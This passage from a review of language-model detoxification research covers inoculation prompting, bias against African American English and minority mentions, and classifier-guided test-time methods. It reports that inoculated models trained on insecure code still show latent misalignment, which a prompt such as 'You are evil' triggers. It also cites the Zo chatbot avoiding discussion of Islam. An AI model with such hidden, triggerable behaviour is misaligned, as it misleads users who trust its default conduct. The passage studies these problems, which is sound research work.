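Tan and colleagues independently developed the method and published it under the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they report that inoculated models still learn the unwanted behaviour. Their models were trained on insecure code with a prompt describing a malicious assistant. They behaved normally by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Similarly, a model trained on hateful replies might write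 them again if given a hostile prompt, or just one that resembles the forum.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow this trigger by inoculating only the examples that contain the bad behaviour. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the behaviour. With forum data, someone would first have to separate abusive posts from harmless ones, which brings back the problem of unreliable classifiers.

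### What minority groups lose

Remedies that rely on toxicity labels also inherit the labels' errors. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied clean training, PPLM and GeDi to GPT-2 medium. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, harmless tweets in African American English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

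Perplexity rose on all three, and most on the tweets in African American English and those that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger settings widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before any treatment, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest tested setting. That setting is extreme, but it leaves the model hardly able to process the dialect.

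Detoxification also made the models' writing worse. Xu and colleagues had people compare continuations from detoxified and untreated models for 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. The detoxified models tended to change the subject after the African American English prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after the white-aligned ones.

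Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all the methods rely on. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many comments that mention minorities do attack them. A model that learns to avoid toxic text therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and mentions of the groups. The researchers warn that speakers of the dialect may have to switch to another to be understood, and that a model which avoids a group's name adds to the stigma. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would discuss Christianity but not Islam. Welbl and colleagues confirmed the loss in their own model, which became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

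Some later methods are more likely to avoid the problem. *CausalDetox* computes its steering direction from pairs of toxic and non-toxic paraphrases. Since both versions have the same subject, the name of the targeted group should largely cancel out of the difference, leaving mainly the hostility. This approach could reduce attacks on a group without making the model avoid writing about the group, but a test on harmless text about each group would have to confirm this.

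Other new methods still follow a classifier directly. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the numerical representation X of the prompt until the continuation scores below 0.5. They add random noise U to the prompt, see how the toxicity score Φ changes, and average over several tries to estimate which direction lowers it:

g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

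μ sets the size of the noise. The method then moves X a small step against g and repeats this a few times. It typically gave the best balance of toxicity and fluency on four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. But whether it intervenes depends on the classifier's score, so a harmless continuation in African American English that scores 0.6 would trigger a change, while a polite attack on a group that scores 0.3 would not.

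Average measures of quality can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a model's test text, and a remedy raises the loss on that dialect by 1.0, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7. The overall loss would rise by only 0.01, half the difference between Li's untreated models.
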